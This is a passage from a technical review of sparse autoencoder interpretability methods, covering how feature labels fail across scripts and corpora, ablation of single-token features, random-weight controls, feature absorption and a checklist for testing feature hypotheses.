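| language | Serbian and Russian, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 10 |
| script, language and wording | English and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 8 |
| all of these and meaning | English and an unrelated Russian sentence | 0.13 | 3 |

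Changing the script changed fewer features than an English paraphrase did, whereas it should have replaced most of them if most responded to particular letters or words. The final token is presumably a full stop in most sentences, so a feature labelled "Olympic athletes" can be active on a full stop, and someone who looked only at the highlighted token would see punctuation. Ending in a full stop would also give even unrelated sentences some features in common, but their overlap is only 0.13.

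Karne then tested labels of this kind, which a language model writes after reading a feature's top examples. The test used features that had subject-matter labels and were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase. The miss rate is the share of cases where such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic | Cyrillic rate divided by Latin rate |
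|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the 95% interval for the ratio is 1.23 to 1.48. The two Serbian versions have the same words and meaning, so the script must account for the difference. Serbian web text is mostly in Latin script, and Karne suggests that features work less well on forms of text that were rarer in training. This is plausible, but the study didn't vary the training data.

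Karne concludes that a label describes a feature's behaviour on well-represented text and may not hold for the concept in general. Some evidence favours the labels: even at layer 53, the features were active on about 70% of the Serbian sentences, although Karne used no Serbian text to select them. The comparison with English also exaggerates the gap, because Karne chose features that were active on the English original, and these are more likely to be active on its paraphrase. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two scripts.

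A miss may also have little effect on the model if a related feature is active instead, as happens with the companion features for Arabic. Karne raises this possibility but did not check which features replaced the missing ones. If a more general sports feature was active instead of "Olympic athletes", the model would have kept much of the meaning, but the label would still be unreliable for anyone monitoring only the "Olympic athletes" feature.

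### Removing features dominated by one word

Changing the input can't show whether the model uses a feature for the word the feature seems to represent. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* uses ablation to test this for features dominated by one word.

The paper's figure of 1.48% for such features in GPT-2 Small comes from dividing the 364 found across all 12 layers by the 24,576 features in one layer's dictionary. They make up 0.12% of the features in all 12 dictionaries. Since 91% of the 364 are in the first layer, layer 8 can contain no more than about 33. Yet Dooms and Wilhelm found that single tokens could activate 76% of the features in that layer, using an SAE from the same public collection.

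The two figures differ so much because they measure different things. A feature counts as single-token only if one word fills at least 60% of its 20 top activations and the next-highest activation is at least 30% lower than the highest. Read literally, the second condition would exclude a feature that responds equally strongly whenever its word appears. The word must also be complete, and dropping this requirement alone raises the count from 364 to 4,227.

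For the ablations, the researchers instead selected features whose output direction was close to the embedding of one token and much less close to any other. They removed each feature wherever it was active in 4,096 passages and measured the change in its token's logit. For comparison, they did the same with random features that came from the same SAE and had similar activations. Removing the selected features lowered the token's logit significantly more than removing the random ones in 178 of 208 tests, each covering one layer of one model with one type of SAE.

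However, ablation changes the prediction of the *next* token, so for a feature active on "Pier", the experiment measures whether another "Pier" becomes less likely to follow, not whether the model can still recognise the one it has just read. The result is therefore better evidence about what the feature promotes than about what it detects.

The selection method alone could also produce this result. In models that use the same embeddings for input and output, a direction close to the embedding of "Pier" automatically raises the logit of "Pier". The researchers checked this by comparing the features with others equally close to a token embedding, and the effect remained significant in eight of nine tests. In Llama 3.1 8B, all 2,872 selected features were active on their expected token at least once. This supports the single-word reading, but only weakly, because a single activation was enough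 to count.

Many of the effects are small. Content nouns are the largest category, and removing a feature for one lowered the noun's logit by 0.063 on average, which reduces its odds by about 6%. Only 13% of the features in this category changed the logit by more than 0.1. Features for numbers had a larger average effect of 0.52.

The researchers also estimated how well the rest of the layer makes up for a missing feature. They multiplied the layer's activation vector directly by the model's output matrix and ranked all tokens by the result. They counted a token as recovered if removing its feature no more than doubled its rank number, with some allowance for tokens near the top. In the two models with SAEs from the LlamaScope collection, 96–98% of tokens recovered. With SAEs from the GemmaScope collection, the rate was 62–71% in the two Gemma 2 models and 91% in Gemma 3 1B.

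They interpret high recovery as redundancy, meaning that other features supply the same information. But the token's rank would also stay the same if the removed feature had contributed very little. Removing all the features for the same word together would help decide between these explanations, because the rank should fall sharply if those features were replacing one another.

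## Errors from sampling, datasets and missing controls

Researchers can misjudge a feature even if they compute every score correctly, because their conclusion also depends on which examples they look at and what they compare them with. For example, they may make the mistake, described earlier, of reading only the strongest activations.

### Sampling across activation levels

To avoid this problem, Bricken and colleagues divided the range of each feature's activations, from zero to the maximum, into 11 equal intervals and sampled evenly from them. One of the researchers read the examples without knowing whether they came from a feature or a neuron. He formed one interpretation of each feature or neuron and scored each interval against it. An interval could get up to 3 points for his confidence, 5 for how well the active tokens fitted, 3 for how well the logit weights fitted and 3 for how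 specific the interpretation was.

He scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons. The median score was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, which means he couldn't form any hypothesis about a typical neuron. Even for features, weaker activations fitted the interpretation less well. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the SAE may learn a slightly different direction for a feature from the correct one, which could make the feature's weak activations inconsistent.

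Scoring was slow, and 412 intervals is only about 2.5 per feature or neuron, so the results are better evidence about features in general than about any particular one. The results also exclude the 460 features (11% of the dictionary) that were never active or extremely rare. Excluding such features could matter much more in other dictionaries. In a comment published with the original paper, Neel Nanda, an outside researcher, described repeating the work on another one-layer model. More than half of his features were active on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these shared a direction that he failed to interpret.

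Sampling equally from intervals of equal width also gives strong activations far more weight than their share of the tokens. Suppose the number of tokens at activation a falls off as e⁻ᵃ, up to a maximum of 11. Only 14% of the active tokens have an activation above 2, but they fill nine of the 11 intervals and make up 82% of the sample. Such a sample is good for testing whether a feature's meaning changes with activation strength. An estimate of the feature's overall specificity should instead use a random sample of active tokens or weight each interval by the number of active tokens it contains.

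Sampling also affects the explanations that language models write. Paulo and colleagues had Llama 3.1 70B explain features using examples on which they were active, chosen in one of three ways. They tested each explanation on active examples from all ten activation deciles and an equal number of inactive ones. The table gives the median scores.

| Examples shown to the explainer | Fuzzing | Detection | Embedding |
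|---|---|---|---|
| strongest activations | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| random activations | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| activations from every quantile | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| none (a random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Explanations based on the strongest activations were better at rejecting text on which the feature was off (higher specificity), but they missed more of the weaker activations (lower sensitivity). Paulo and colleagues point out that testing the explanations only on strong activations would have hidden this weakness.

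An explanation based on one feature's strongest activations described buffers as things that separate or protect. Examples from its whole activation range also included "buff" and "Buffy", and an explanation that mentioned these words raised detection accuracy from 0.74 to 0.93. The feature seems to respond to a string of letters more than to a concept.

For another feature, the strongest activations worked better than random examples. They led to an explanation about food, often leftovers, with a detection accuracy of 0.89. Random examples produced a vague explanation about words near prepositions and articles, with an accuracy of 0.54. The strongest activations can therefore be the best source of a hypothesis, but one should test it on the whole range of activations.

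### Readings that depend on the corpus

Even a sample that covers every activation level will miss some of the text a feature responds to if the corpus doesn't contain it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes how a neuron in BERT, an early language model, could appear to encode one simple concept in one dataset and a different concept in another. The paper attributes this illusion partly to the narrow range of sentences in common corpora.

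SAE features can mislead in the same way. Bricken and colleagues think some of their features are very likely peculiar to the Pile. Their feature for "pone", the journal abbreviation, is active on 0.02% of tokens. They infer from this that at least one token in 10,000 in the Pile abbreviates the name of a PLOS journal. In a corpus of novels, the same feature would hardly ever be active on "pone". Its top examples would be the remaining weak activations, and a reader might interpret the feature entirely differently.

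A feature that appears to be dead in one sample may be active in different text or longer passages. Paulo and colleagues studied an SAE with 131,000 features, trained on Gemma 2 9B. They ran the model on 10 million tokens of RedPajama, a collection of web text, in passages of 256 tokens. About 15% of the features were never active, and 30% were active no more than 200 times. With text from the Pile, which is closer to the SAE's training data, these figures fell to 1% and 15%. With RedPajama passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, 5% of the features were never active.

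In a smaller SAE with 16,000 features, only about 10% were active fewer than 200 times on RedPajama. Paulo and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data, but larger dictionaries also tend to contain rarer features, which would reach 200 activations less often in any corpus. The improvement from changing the corpus is better evidence of dataset-specific features.

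The explanations were about equally good on both corpora, with a median detection accuracy of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. But a feature needs enough activations to be explained and scored, so the comparison leaves out the features that the change of corpus affects most.

Specificity depends on the corpus even when a feature behaves identically in both. Suppose the Arabic feature is active on 60% of Arabic tokens (an assumed figure). Since its specificity is 81% when Arabic makes up 0.13% of the data, it must also be active on about 0.018% of other tokens. If these two rates stay the same and only the amount of Arabic changes, the results are as follows:

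| Arabic share of the corpus | Specificity | Highest possible proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 25% | 9.2 |
| 0.13% | 81% | 6.6 |
| 5% | 99.4% | 3.0 |

Specificity figures from different corpora are therefore not comparable unless the context is about equally common in them.

Tests with equal numbers of active and inactive passages can greatly overstate an explanation's precision when the feature is rare. Suppose an explanation leads a judge to accept 90% of the active passages and 10% of the inactive ones. In a balanced test, 90% of the accepted passages are active. If the feature is active in only one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text, fewer than 1% of the passages accepted there would be active.

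Randomly chosen inactive passages also seldom contain the tokens that would show an explanation is too broad. For example, if a feature responds to "stop" only in "bus stop", few of these passages will contain "stop" in other contexts. If a token makes up one in 100,000, there is only about a 3% chance that 100 random passages of 32 tokens will contain it. Paulo and colleagues suggest drawing harder counterexamples from features with similar directions.

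### Controls with random weights

Even if a feature is active only on Arabic in every corpus, that doesn't show that the language model has learned anything about Arabic. A token's activation vector depends on the token even in an untrained network, so an SAE may find features for particular tokens there too.

Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model to see how much structure comes from the data alone. Shuffling keeps the distribution of the weights but destroys what the model has learned. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its features responded to single tokens, such as "span", "file" and "nature". Others were active on seemingly arbitrary parts of familiar contexts such as computer code, and the researchers could not find interpretations of them that made much sense. They concluded that training creates a richer structure than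 the distribution of tokens does alone.

Likelihood ratio scores might not reveal this difference. If a feature of a shuffled model were active only on one Arabic letter, it would have a specificity of 100% for Arabic script and the highest possible PMI with that letter.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar control on larger models. They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and trained SAEs on several versions of each:

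- the ordinary trained model;
- the model before any training;
- the model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals;
- the same randomised model, but with the trained embeddings;
- the trained model with a new random vector in place of the embedding every time a token occurs.

The last version is the strictest control because no token has a consistent representation in it. Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B explain them, and scored the explanations by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the strictest control scored close to chance.

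In the smaller models, the randomised versions scored relatively low. This fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that automated scores could distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. The problem seems to grow with model size, so a control that works on a small model may not be enough for a large one.

Heap and colleagues consider two reasons why a random network might produce explainable features. One is that the input may already be a combination of a few features out of many, and the network preserves this structure. If x = Dz, where z is mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions, multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. The directions change, but z is as sparse as before. The other is that random networks might make their inputs sparser. Experiments with small artificial networks gave some support to both.

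One feature of a randomised model was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Llama generated the explanation that the feature responds to nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something. Someone who read only this explanation might think the feature represents an abstract concept, when it responds to one token.

To distinguish such features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation is spread over different tokens. If qₜ is the share of the total activation that falls on token t in the feature's top examples, the entropy is

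H = −Σₜ qₜ log qₜ.

The entropy H is zero for a feature active on one token and log 8, or 2.1 nats, for a feature spread evenly over eight. Entropy increased in later layers of the trained models, but in the randomised models it tended to be lower and did not increase in the same way. The trained version of the largest model had features with both high entropy and high fuzzing scores, whereas in its randomised versions, features with higher entropy generally had worse explanations.

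Heap and colleagues recommend routinely using randomised models as baselines and measuring how abstract features are. Entropy measures abstractness only roughly. Like token concentration, it can't distinguish a feature for "the" in physics from a feature for "the" everywhere, and calculating it from top examples ignores weaker activations. Heap and colleagues also say their results don't rule out that SAEs find more in trained models than in random ones.

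Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and randomised part of the SAE. In one baseline, they fixed the features' directions at random values, so that training could affect only when each feature was active. In another, they fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine what activates a feature, and trained its threshold and direction. A third let the directions change during training but required a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values. They compared the baselines with fully trained SAEs:

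| Measure | Baselines | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| automated interpretability score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| predicting labelled concepts from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| making targeted changes to the model's output | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These results are a serious problem for anyone who uses such scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's own features. But the third baseline is less random than it sounds. In Gemma 2 2B, one of the models tested, activation vectors have 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction can reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that starting direction, which is almost 30 times the typical chance value. The two baselines with completely fixed parts are therefore better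 controls.

Paulo and colleagues also tested an untrained SAE. Its features had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, close to the 0.51 for random explanations and far below the 0.76 for a trained SAE. The models and measures differ, but the two studies suggest that training only part of an SAE is enough to get most of the score. Using only an untrained SAE as the baseline would not reveal this.

### Missed cases and feature absorption

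A feature can pass all these controls and still miss particular words in its context. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) studies one cause, feature absorption, in which a feature for a broad context is off on certain tokens because a more specific feature has taken over its role. For example, a feature for words that begin with S might be off on "short" because the feature for "short" also carries its first-letter information.

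A small calculation shows why the sparsity penalty encourages absorption. Suppose the model represents "begins with S" by a direction u and "short" by a direction v, both of length 1 and at right angles. On the word "short", the activation vector is u + v. An SAE with a feature for each direction would activate both at 1, for a total of 2. But if the feature for "short" has the direction (u + v)/√2, an activation of √2 is enough to reconstruct the vector exactly. The feature for S can then be off, and the penalty falls by 29%. The encoder can easily produce this pattern by giving the feature for S the weights u − v, so that its activation is 1 on other words that begin with S and 0 on "short".

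Absorption differs from feature splitting, which divides a context into parts that a person could describe, such as the letters and digits in base64. With absorption, the broad feature still looks broad but has exceptions that its top examples don't reveal. The Arabic feature is off on "al-" where another feature is active, which could be either splitting or absorption.

Researchers can investigate by measuring how much of the activation vector lies along the broad feature's direction when the feature is off. In the example, this component is 1 on "short", as it is on every other word that begins with S. The model still represents the first letter, but the SAE has assigned it to a different feature. In a real dictionary, many directions overlap, so a large component would support this interpretation but not prove it.

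Overall sensitivity can hide absorption. If "short" makes up 2% of the words that begin with S, a feature that misses only this word has a sensitivity of 98% overall but zero on "short". Sensitivity is therefore worth calculating separately for each common token in the context.

Generated text lets researchers measure sensitivity when no program can recognise the context, but Tian and colleagues used only ten texts per feature. If all 1,347 of their features had a true sensitivity of 80% and the texts were independent, about 44 features would be active on five or fewer texts by chance, compared with the 82 they found. Fewer than one would be active on two or fewer texts, but they found 23, so these serious failures are very unlikely to be due to chance.

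This method could still miss absorption. The language model writes new texts that resemble examples on which the feature was active, and the feature is never active on "short" in those examples, so the new texts may seldom test that word. A proxy based on a definition of the context, such as every word that begins with S, includes "short". The two methods complement each other where such a definition exists.

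An SAE may also lack a feature for a context that the language model represents. Korznikov and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial data built from 3,200 known random directions in 100 dimensions. About 20 directions were active in each sample, and some were active much more often than others. Three of the four kinds of SAE recovered only 7–9% of the directions, although they reconstructed about 71% of the variance. The fourth, which allows a fixed number of active features per sample, recovered 43%.

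The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most frequent directions. Based on the distribution of frequencies, the top 7–9% are those active in more than about 3% of samples. Arabic script is much rarer than that, yet Bricken and colleagues found several features for it, so these numbers don't carry over directly to language models. But the experiment does show that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs well while missing most of the rare features.

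### A checklist

Before relying on a context hypothesis, a researcher can check the following:

- Use text similar to the SAE's training data, in passages of the same length, and repeat the test on a second corpus.
- Test the hypothesis on new examples from the whole range of activations, and report specificity by activation level along with how common the context is.
- Include text where the same tokens occur outside the context.
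- Calculate sensitivity for individual tokens, and see which other features are active where this one is off.
- If no program can recognise the context, have a language model write new examples of it.
- Run the same analysis on a language model with shuffled weights and on a partly random SAE, and publish those scores too.
- State how many dead or rare features the analysis leaves out.
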